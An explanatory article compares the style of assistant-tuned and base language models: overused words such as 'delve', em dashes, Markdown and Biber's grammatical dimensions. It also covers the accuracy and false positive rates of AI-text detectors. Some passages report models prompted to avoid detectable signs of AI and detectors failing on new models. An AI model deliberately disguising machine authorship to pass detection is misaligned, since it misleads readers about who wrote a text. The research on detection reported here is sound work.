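# How assistant-tuned text differs in style from base-model text, and what this means for detecting AI authorship

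## What is assistant-tuned text, and how is its style measured?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. This produces a base model, which continues almost any text in roughly the same style. Most developers then train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and please its users. This later stage is called post-training, and assistant-tuned text is text written by models that have gone through it, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their prose has a polished, regular style that many readers have learned to spot. Researchers compare it with base-model text to learn what post-training does to language, and because teachers and publishers want to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading.

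*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows the difference by giving two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida that year, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law, a stray line about plant breeders' rights, and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning that base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences, then stops. Both models name the right president, but the base model's output resembles a scraped web page that might contain the sentence, while the tuned model's output is a reply to somebody.

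### From predicting tokens to answering users

Both models work in the same way. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and recalculates the probabilities for the next token. If it picks "all", the new probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of".

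The rule for picking a token, called decoding, is separate from the model and affects style. Its best-known setting is temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and the probability of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same input gives the same output every time. Another common setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, discards the least likely tokens. With a cut-off of 0.95, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, which rules out "of" in the second step above.

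Pretraining teaches a model these probabilities by having it predict the next token of real documents, billions of times, and adjusting its internal weights after each error. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Lambert explains that the objective is still next-token prediction, but trainers score only the predictions of the answer, so the model learns to produce answers rather than instructions.

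Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a human rater or another model has marked the better answer. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a given answer token by token, whereas preference training compares whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. Many recent models go through a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with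 checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Lambert credits supervised fine-tuning mainly with the question-and-answer format and preference training mainly with style, though testing that division requires experiments on models saved between the stages.

Input to a tuned model also follows a fixed layout called the chat template. Special markers show where the user's message starts and ends, and a final marker opens the assistant's turn. The model is still continuing a text, but the text is now a transcript in which the assistant writes next. In an exercise in Lambert's book, a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, is given prompts in this template and rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of supervised fine-tuning, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

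### Surprisal, entropy and burstiness

The probabilities that a model uses for writing can also score a text that already exists. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter, and Jurafsky and Martin note that their misses clustered at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations were possible. Surprisal puts a number on each such miss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Here is a short sentence with made-up probabilities:

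| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| rain | 1/64 | 6 |
| stopped | 1/8 | 3 |
| at | 1/16 | 4 |
| noon | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 18 bits over six tokens, an average of 3, which is the log-perplexity of the text. Perplexity is 2 to the power of that average, here 8, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had faced eight equally likely tokens at each step. If the sentence instead said that the rain stopped at "Antwerp", a word with a probability of 1/1024, that word would contribute 10 bits and the perplexity of the sentence would rise from 8 to about 20. These figures always depend on the model that does the scoring, so the same text can have a different perplexity under a different model.

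Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. After "so long and thanks for", the four probabilities above give an entropy of about 1.75 bits. After "so long and thanks for all", entropy falls to about 1.02 bits because one candidate is much more likely than the others. A writer can still pick an unlikely word where entropy is low, and that word will have high surprisal.

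Burstiness is how much a text varies from one part to the next. Some authors measure it as variation in surprisal between tokens. The six surprisals in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.6 bits, while six tokens at exactly 3 bits each would have the same perplexity but no burstiness. Other authors measure variation in sentence length, so three sentences of 5, 31 and 12 words are burstier than three of 16 words each. A text can be bursty by one measure but not the other, so a claim about burstiness is hard to check unless its author names the measure.

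### Three ways to measure style

The simplest measure is how often a model uses a word compared with people. If a word appears three times in 1,500 words of model output, its rate is 2 per thousand. If people writing comparable texts use it 0.1 times per thousand, the model's rate is 20 times the human rate. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) reports these ratios for six models. GPT-4o, a tuned model from OpenAI, used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate. Ratios for rare words can be misleading, because a few outputs can inflate them. In the same data, the base model Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times. Tuned versions of Llama 3 overused "continuation" because some of their outputs began by announcing a continuation. It therefore helps to check how many outputs contain the word. "Tapestry"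 appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs, so its high ratio wasn't due to a few unusual texts.

Researchers can count grammatical constructions in the same way as words. Most studies use a list of features that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988, which has 66 or 67 entries depending on the version. The features include nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"), passives that name no agent, hedges such as "almost", and mean word length. Their values differ widely between registers, the varieties of language that suit particular situations, so a model that wrote every text like a lecture would resemble human speakers in lectures but not in phone calls. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore compares 67 features of each model's output with human samples one register at a time, including conversation, how-to guides and stories.

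Single features are hard to interpret, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) scores texts on Biber's six dimensions, each a set of features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from involved, conversational prose to informational prose, and another from narrative to non-narrative. The benchmark also measures how much style changes within human texts, and in English the second parts scored on average 1.5 points further towards the informational end than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore compared each model's output with the second part of the human text, and divided the average difference by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts.

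The remaining measure uses a detector, a program that scores a text for signs of machine writing. Some detectors use the surprisal that an existing language model assigns to the text; others, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. The flag rate is the share of texts whose score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text, so a flag rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector flags. To compare detectors fairly, researchers set each one's threshold so that it flags the same small share of human texts, such as 1%, and then measure how much machine text it catches.

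Estimating a low false positive rate takes many human texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 150 false accusations at a university that checks 10,000 honest essays.

### Matched continuations and their confounds

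These measures can isolate the effect of tuning only if the base-model and tuned text cover the same topics. The standard way to ensure this is matched continuation, in which researchers cut a human text in two, give the opening to a base model and to its tuned version, and compare both outputs with what the human author wrote next. Reinhart and colleagues did this with 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, using about 500 words as the opening and the next 500 or so as the human baseline. They dropped every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290 in their main collection. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter openings of 75 to 100 tokens from news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Where possible,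 its human texts predate ChatGPT's release, because later "human" writing may contain machine text.

Prompt format is the hardest thing to match between base and tuned models. Base models simply continued the text that Milička and colleagues gave them. The tuned models tended to treat it as a task, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, until the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same manner and style. Anand and colleagues deliberately used different prompts for the two models. For a news story about SpaceX's attempt to land a rocket on a floating platform, the base model received only the first 75 or so tokens. The tuned model received a chat message with a summary of the story, a request for a news article, and the opening words to begin with. The researchers cut the shared opening from both outputs before running any detector on them.

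Each model thus works in its natural format, but the inputs differ. The tuned model's input indicates where the story is going and includes less of the human author's prose. The wording of the request also affects style. Reinhart and colleagues asked for the same style, tone and diction as the human sample, so their results show how closely a tuned model can imitate human style. The request in the SpaceX example does not ask the model to match a style, so its result is closer to the model's default style.

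Length is easier to control. A tuned model stops when its answer is complete, while a base model may run on until the program cuts it off. Detectors also need a fair amount of text (vendors recommend about 250 words). Anand and colleagues kept only outputs whose length in characters was within 20% of the human continuation. They also decoded both models identically, at temperature 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95 and no repetition penalty. If one model had run at a lower temperature, its text would have been more predictable for that reason alone, and a reader might have attributed the difference to training.

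Base models also break down more often. They fall into loops, as with Deborah, and a detector's result or a word count may then reflect the loop rather than the style. Low temperature can cause the same failure in any model. At temperature 0, some of the models Milička and colleagues tested in Czech repeated one sentence or paragraph endlessly. Anand and colleagues filtered out degenerate base-model text and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself a tuned model, rank the rest. This removes the broken text, but the remaining samples are better than a base model's typical output and may reflect Claude's preferences. If they do, the comparison probably understates the gap between base and tuned text.

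### Machine origin and assistant manner

Whether a text reads like an assistant's work depends on its wording, but whether a machine wrote it depends on how it was produced. Among the matched continuations of Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models', although machines had written all of them. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The researchers therefore treat a detector's output as a sign that a style is distinguishable from human style, not as proof of who wrote the text.

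Detectors also miss some assistant-written text. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 labeled 66% of the model's scientific abstracts as fully human, while it classified all 100 human abstracts correctly. A new version of Pangram in May did much better on the same model, presumably because its makers had added examples of the model's output to the training data. A person can also write in the assistant style, through training or imitation, and a detector that responds to style would then misclassify that person's text as AI-written.

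ChatGPT's prose differs from human prose in both origin and style, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of each. Base-model text is also machine-generated but, at least in older models, shares much of its style with human writing. A detector that responds to machine origin should flag base-model text about as often as assistant-tuned text, while one that responds to the assistant style should leave most base-model text unflagged.

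## Which words and phrases does assistant-tuned text overuse?

The best-known marks of the assistant style are single words such as "delve" and "crucial". Researchers have counted these words in millions of documents and found that they clearly became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The role of tuning is less clear, because almost all of the counts compare text that an assistant wrote or edited with text by people, and very few include a base model.

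### Excess vocabulary in biomedical abstracts

Scientific abstracts are useful for finding the words that chatbots favour, because there are millions of them, each has a date, and many scientists now use a chatbot to polish their English. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from studies of the COVID pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They then extended a straight line through the word's frequencies in 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, and compared that prediction with the actual figure.

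The ratio of observed to expected frequency is more useful for rare words, and the difference between the two is more useful for common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. The share of abstracts containing the common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so if nothing else changed how biomedical authors use the word, they used a language model on at least 5.2% of abstracts.

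Combining words raises this lower bound, since an abstract edited by a language model may contain "crucial" but not "potential". A set of 291 rarer words gave a bound of 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "additionally", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or more than 200,000 papers a year.

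In 2024, 454 words appeared in the medical literature more often than expected, and 379 of them were matters of style rather than subject. Two thirds of those style words were verbs. One abstract from 2023 contains the phrase "a comprehensive grasp of the intricate interplay between", which would fit almost any topic. Words that suddenly become common usually name new subjects, such as "Zika", which appeared 40 times as often as expected in 2017, and "remdesivir" and "lockdown" during the pandemic.

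*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) refines the method and extends it to 2025, using open-access papers. In its example, the word "these" should have appeared in 33 of every 100 abstracts in December 2025, judging by its frequency from 2018 to 2022, but it appeared in 50. AI editing therefore added the word to at least 17 of the 67 abstracts that would have lacked it, so at least 17% of all abstracts were edited. Models will also have edited some of the 33 abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, but those edits don't change the count. If models edited both groups at the same rate, the share of edited abstracts is at least 17 out of 67, or about 25%. The general formula for this lower bound is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *q* is the observed share of abstracts containing the word and *p* is the expected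 share.

The paper's figures by country give some reason to doubt the assumption of an equal rate. Before ChatGPT, authors in mainly English-speaking countries used the marker words more than authors elsewhere. In 2025, an estimated 37% of papers from those countries had AI help, compared with 72% from other countries. Authors who would have used a marker word unaided may therefore be less likely to use a chatbot, in which case the safe bound for "these" is between 17% and 25%. A simulation recovered the true share of edited texts to within two percentage points, but the simulated texts had the equal rate built in.

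With larger sets of marker words, the formula gives 31% of abstracts for 2024, more than twice the earlier bound. For December 2025, it gives 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The full-paper figure includes any paper in which a model was used to write or edit part of a section, even lightly. In random 255-word excerpts, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods.

These estimates depend on extending a straight-line trend three years past its last data point. People may also have picked up the favoured words from reading AI text, and the method would count their unaided writing as AI-edited. Holzwarth and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing, and point out that over 70% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using language models for help with writing. For the study of style, the list of words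 matters more than the exact percentage, but the list shows assistants' habits only after authors have removed whatever they disliked.

### The words that followed "delve"

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms, most of them from earlier studies of AI vocabulary. The table gives the share of articles containing each word, by year.

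| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| crucial | 29.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.7% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), an earlier study by the same two authors, reports that "delve" had the largest increase in frequency in the Scopus database between 2022 and 2024, at 1,582%, followed by "underscore" at 1,046%. In the MDPI articles, the frequency of "delve" then fell by more than half within a year, and 30 of the 80 terms became rarer in 2025. "Underscores" continued to rise, and "robust" and "enhance" each gained about 13 percentage points.

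Newer models may use "delve" less, or authors may have learned to delete it, and it is impossible to tell which from counts in published articles. Either way, a list of telltale words from 2024 would work less well on text from 2025. Some of the words now increasing most in frequency are also useless as evidence about a single text, because so many articles contained them before ChatGPT.

The levels in the table are probably higher than in science as a whole. Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors used AI to edit at least 21% of 2024 abstracts in MDPI journals and at least 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. But the upward trend isn't confined to one publisher, or to abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks 20 "surge words" in preprints on arXiv, an online archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The rate of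 these words rose from 0.240% in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025 in abstracts, and from 0.110% to 0.254% in the bodies of the papers, almost the same proportional increase.

In at least one case, a developer has traced a verbal habit to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Several months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins on average about 78 times as often as other responses.

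OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit of mentioning these creatures also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects that some of the rewarded answers were included in later fine-tuning data and reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had it too, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model. The company added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress the habit.

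OpenAI published percentages rather than raw counts, so outsiders cannot tell how common the word "goblin" was. OpenAI's account is still better evidence about tuning than any comparison with human authors, because a fashion in human writing would not have concentrated in one personality setting, and because OpenAI could track the increase in such words during training.

### Repeated phrases and stock formulas

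Models also repeat whole phrases. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared about eight million words and punctuation marks of model output with an equal amount of human text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model output and 870 times in the human text, or roughly 350 and 110 times per million. The number of different four-word sequences was 69% of the total number of such sequences in the model output and 89% in the human text, where 100% would mean that no sequence recurred.

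Part of this gap may arise because the model texts are various models' responses to a set of prompts, while Massaro drew the human texts at random rather than matching them by topic. Several answers to one prompt would share phrases even if people had written them. The comparison also includes no base model. Base models are prone to repeating themselves in loops, so a simple count of repeated sequences might be higher for them than for their tuned versions.

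The same paper includes a smaller comparison of repeated phrases in two memoirs. *The Inner Life of an AI*, a short memoir ChatGPT generated in 2022, contains "as an AI" 110 times, "I began to" more than 50 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. In an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, a memoir first published in 1918, the most frequent three-word phrase is "he could not", which appears 22 times. The first book's subject explains many of its references to being an AI, but hardly its repeated use of "despite these challenges".

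The evidence is mixed for transitions such as "moreover" and "furthermore", which have a reputation as signs of AI. Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 for words that language models overuse, and the answers included "moreover", "furthermore" and "thus". All three became rarer in MDPI articles between 2021 and 2025, with "moreover" falling from 3.9% of articles to 2.0%. Even 3.9% seems low for a word that so often opens a sentence in academic prose. The search may have missed capitalised instances, and if so, the fall is weak evidence of how often authors begin sentences this way. But Kobak and colleagues found "additionally" and "notably" in excess and included both in their ten common marker words.

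Hedging formulas ("it is important to note that") and affirming openers ("Great question!") are harder to document from published papers. Caution is normal in scientific writing, so a hedge stands out less there than in a letter or a story. Affirming openers belong to conversation, so they wouldn't be expected in an abstract. A fair count would compare how often these phrases appear in assistant, human and base-model replies to the same questions.

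Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list called "Signs of AI writing". It includes many stock phrases, including openers like "Certainly!" that contributors paste into articles along with the rest of a chatbot's answer. The list is useful for finding patterns to look for, but it collects what editors have noticed in suspicious contributions and does not measure how often the same patterns appear in human writing or base-model text.

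### What experienced readers notice

Some readers can recognise the style very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, they had a model write a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60. The machine-written half of each batch came from a different source: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-pro, GPT-4o with its output paraphrased, and o1-pro told to avoid known signs of AI. For every article, readers gave a verdict, a confidence score and a paragraph of explanation.

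Four people who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than chance on the first batch. They caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. These five then judged all the batches, with no training and no feedback on their mistakes. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which o1-pro had written. But five people are a small sample, and the researchers had recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the best reader in an initial trial.

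The expert readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, and common giveaways included "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". Less experienced readers had tended to suspect any elaborate word, but the experts knew which words the models favour, including plain ones. For example, human journalists repeatedly write "says", while o1-pro varied the verb with "notes" and "explains".

Readers mentioned sentence structure in 36% of explanations. One complained of the pattern "it's not just this, it's this" and of lists with exactly three items. Readers also mentioned flawless grammar, vaguely optimistic endings, and quoted experts who all sound like the article itself. One reader paid attention to names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles.

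Apart from the names, these are cues that readers reported, and nobody counted how often each one occurred in the human articles. Some cues misled readers. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". One expert who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude caught only 80% of its articles and flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. Another expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and caught 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles, which contained plenty of both, and none of those written to avoid detection.

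The experts' success as a group therefore depended on them looking for different signs, and a reader who relied on only one could fail badly when the model changed. The experiment included no base-model articles, so it did not test whether the same people would recognise machine text without the assistant style.

### Em dashes and Markdown

Many readers now treat the em dash, the long dash that can replace a comma or a colon, as a sign of ChatGPT. They see Markdown, which formats plain text with marks such as asterisks for bold and hash signs for headings, in much the same way. In the preprint *The Last Fingerprint*, the independent researcher Freeburg (2026) measured both in twelve tuned models. Most of the models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, with no instructions about punctuation or layout. The table shows some of the results as rates per thousand words, counting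 headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text as Markdown features.

| Writer | Em dashes | Markdown features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | not reported |

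The human average covers a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so some published authors use far more dashes than any of these models. The models also differ too much for the dash to be a general mark of assistants. It was frequent in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used it less than half as often as the average human essay, and the two Llama models never used it. Treating dashes as proof of AI would miss text from those models and wrongly flag quite a few human essayists.

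Instructions also affect dashes and Markdown differently. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without Markdown, the formatting disappeared almost completely from every model's essays. GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 dashes per thousand words, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.19. Freeburg suggests that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash survives the instruction because it is also ordinary punctuation. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude shows that this explanation cannot apply equally to every model.

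Freeburg ran the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same ten topics to see what tuning contributes. The base model used 4 em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per thousand), and the tuned version used none in 9,241 words. In this family, tuning removed the few em dashes there were rather than adding more, as the popular belief implies it would.

Four dashes are very little evidence. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's text by chance about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the dashes are independent, but a single essay could contain all four. The tuned version's zero is better supported, because the two tuned Llama models also produced no dashes in the roughly 40,000 words of the main experiment.

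Markdown use also declined, from 28 features in the base model's essays to 5 in the tuned model's, or from 3.4 to 0.5 per thousand words. The same tuned model produced 1.9 per thousand words in the main experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but both rates are below the base model's. This decline is also unexpected, since headings and bullet points are among the most familiar features of a chatbot's answers. Base models, however, learn from web pages, many of which have headings and lists.

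Freeburg concludes that base models have a slight tendency towards dashes, which some companies amplify in tuning and others suppress. The Llama results fit suppression. There is no equally direct evidence of amplification, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released base versions of GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 for outsiders to test.

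## How does its grammar differ from base-model text?

The evidence about tuning is better for grammar than for vocabulary or punctuation, because two large studies gave base and tuned models the same openings and counted grammatical constructions in the continuations. In both, the best base models stayed close to human grammar. Most tuned models moved towards a denser style with more nouns, even when the opening came from a novel or a conversation.

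### From features to dimensions

Both studies use Biber's list of features. A program labels each word in a text with its part of speech, counts the constructions on the list and converts the counts to comparable rates. Some of these rates rise and fall together. For example, a text with many contractions usually has many uses of "I" and "you" and relatively few long words. Biber found such groups through factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises the correlations between all pairs of features in a few dimensions. A feature's loading on a dimension shows how strongly it is associated with it. Features whose loadings have the same sign tend to occur together, and a text with many features of one sign tends to have few of the other.

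To place a text on a dimension, researchers express each feature's rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then add the values for features at one pole and subtract those for features at the other. Some versions also weight each feature by its loading. Suppose a chat transcript has contractions 2 standard deviations above average, second-person pronouns 1 above and nouns 1.5 below. Those three features alone would give it a score of 2 + 1 − (−1.5) = 4.5 on the first dimension, well towards the involved end.

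The table lists Biber's six dimensions with some of their typical features. Where the last column has a dash, a low score means only that the features in the middle column are rare.

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | contractions, "I" and "you", present tense, verbs such as "believe" | nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns |
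| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | past tense, "he" and "she", present participial clauses | – |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations | adverbs, especially of time and place ("now", "here") |
| 4. Persuasive or neutral | infinitives, "will", "must", if-clauses | – |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract | passives, connectives such as "therefore" | – |
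| 6. Elaborated on the spot or carefully integrated | "that" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" | – |

On the fifth dimension, "abstract" describes the form of the sentences rather than their topic, so a repair manual full of passives would score high on it.

### What tuning changed in Llama 3

Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features in 500-word continuations written by six models. Four were Meta's Llama 3 models, with a base and a tuned version at each of two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only in tuned form. The next table uses invented sentences to illustrate the features that differed most clearly.

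| Feature | Invented example | Use compared with human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The ferry left the harbour, *scattering the gulls*. | 2 to 5 times as often in tuned models |
| Nominalisation | The *cancellation* caused widespread *disappointment*. | 1.5 to 2 times as often in tuned models |
| "That" clause as subject | *That the ferry was late* surprised nobody. | more often in all four tuned models |
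| Phrasal coordination | It was a *slow and noisy* crossing. | more often in all four tuned models |
| Agentless passive | The engine *was repaired* overnight. | about half as often in GPT-4o |
| Clausal coordination | The engine failed, *and the ferry drifted*. | less often in both GPT-4o models, more often in every Llama |
| Downtoner | The ferry *barely* moved. | more often in both GPT-4o models, less often in every Llama |

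The Llama base models used most of these features about as often as humans did. Each tuned model had the same pretraining as its base version, so its extra participles and nominalisations must come from tuning or from the chat format that tuning requires. Reinhart and colleagues asked only the tuned models to match the opening's style, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain the gap.

In the last two rows of the table, however, both base and tuned Llama models depart from human usage in the same direction, so those habits probably come from Llama's pretraining. Comparing one company's chatbot with human authors can therefore mislead. Someone who compared only tuned Llama with people might think that avoiding "barely" and "nearly" is part of the assistant style, but the base model avoids them too and GPT-4o overuses them.

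Word choice followed the same pattern as the main grammatical features. Both GPT-4o models used "camaraderie", "palpable" and "intricate" at more than 100 times the human rate, and used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. The tuned Llama models' rates for individual words were also further from human rates than the base models' rates were. The studies of scientific vocabulary lacked this comparison with base models, and it suggests that tuning is responsible for much of the overuse. But it covers only one family of models and does not directly show why ChatGPT overuses "delve".

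Reinhart and colleagues also tested how well the grammatical features alone separate each model's text from human text. They trained a simple classifier, which adds up weighted feature rates, on one collection of texts and tested it on another. It was right about 95% of the time for GPT-4o, 96% for GPT-4o Mini, and 90 to 92% for the tuned Llamas. It was right only 73 to 75% of the time for the base Llamas, where guessing would give 50%.

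A random forest, a second kind of classifier, can also use combinations of features, such as many nouns together with few pronouns. It typically reached 93 to 98% accuracy, and Reinhart and colleagues infer that these combinations help to distinguish base-model text from human text. The classifier may be partly detecting defects. Base models sometimes repeat themselves, and their continuations of podcast transcripts averaged about 635 words, compared with 484 for the human ones. Either way, a text can use each feature at a normal rate and still be distinguishable from human writing.

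The classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, an older tuned model. Classifiers trained on tuned models' text still beat chance, while those trained on base Llama text scored exactly 50%. The tuned models therefore share some grammatical patterns across companies, but the patterns that identify base Llama text don't help identify GPT-3.5's.

### The preference for nouns

Other researchers have found the same density in tuned models, although without a base model for comparison. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with ChatGPT-3.5 texts on the same topics. ChatGPT used more nouns, nominalisations and adjectives before nouns, and fewer past-tense verbs, adverbs and third-person pronouns. Its 50 most frequent words included 18 content words,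 such as "ethical", "challenges" and "impact". The 50 most frequent words in the human texts included two content words, "people" and "other", and the rest were grammatical words such as "the" and "not".

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found that models used longer words, more present participles and more nominalisations than either students or expert writers, which suggests that formality alone does not explain ChatGPT's style. Model style also seems to carry over into text that people write with a model's help. In a user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model contained half as many pronouns as those written without one.

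The effect is weaker in scientific writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model using linguistic features separated LLM text from human scientific text only modestly. Given one text of each kind, it would pick out the LLM text about 65% of the time. Scientific prose is already dense and full of nouns, so it has less room to shift in that direction.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT writes this way because it has no communicative needs of its own and can't judge those of its readers. Verbs, tenses and pronouns tie a sentence to a situation, and on this account the model avoids them because it has no situation to refer to. The Llama results count against this explanation, because a base model has no more communicative needs than a chatbot, yet it uses nominalisations and participial clauses at nearly human rates.

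### Shifts along the dimensions

Milička and colleagues tested 16 models, several of them with more than one temperature or prompt. For English, they prompted the models with the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a collection of contemporary British writing. Each score is a model's average shift divided by the standard error of the differences within human texts, so a model whose output was 3 points too informational would score 15 if that standard error were 0.2. To get one overall figure per model, they squared the six scores, added them and took the square root.

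The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style. Its overall shift was about as large as the change between the first and second parts of a human text. OpenAI's davinci-002, a base model from before AI output became common on the web, also did well, especially on the third dimension, where most other models failed. But its shifts on the first, second and fourth dimensions were statistically significant.

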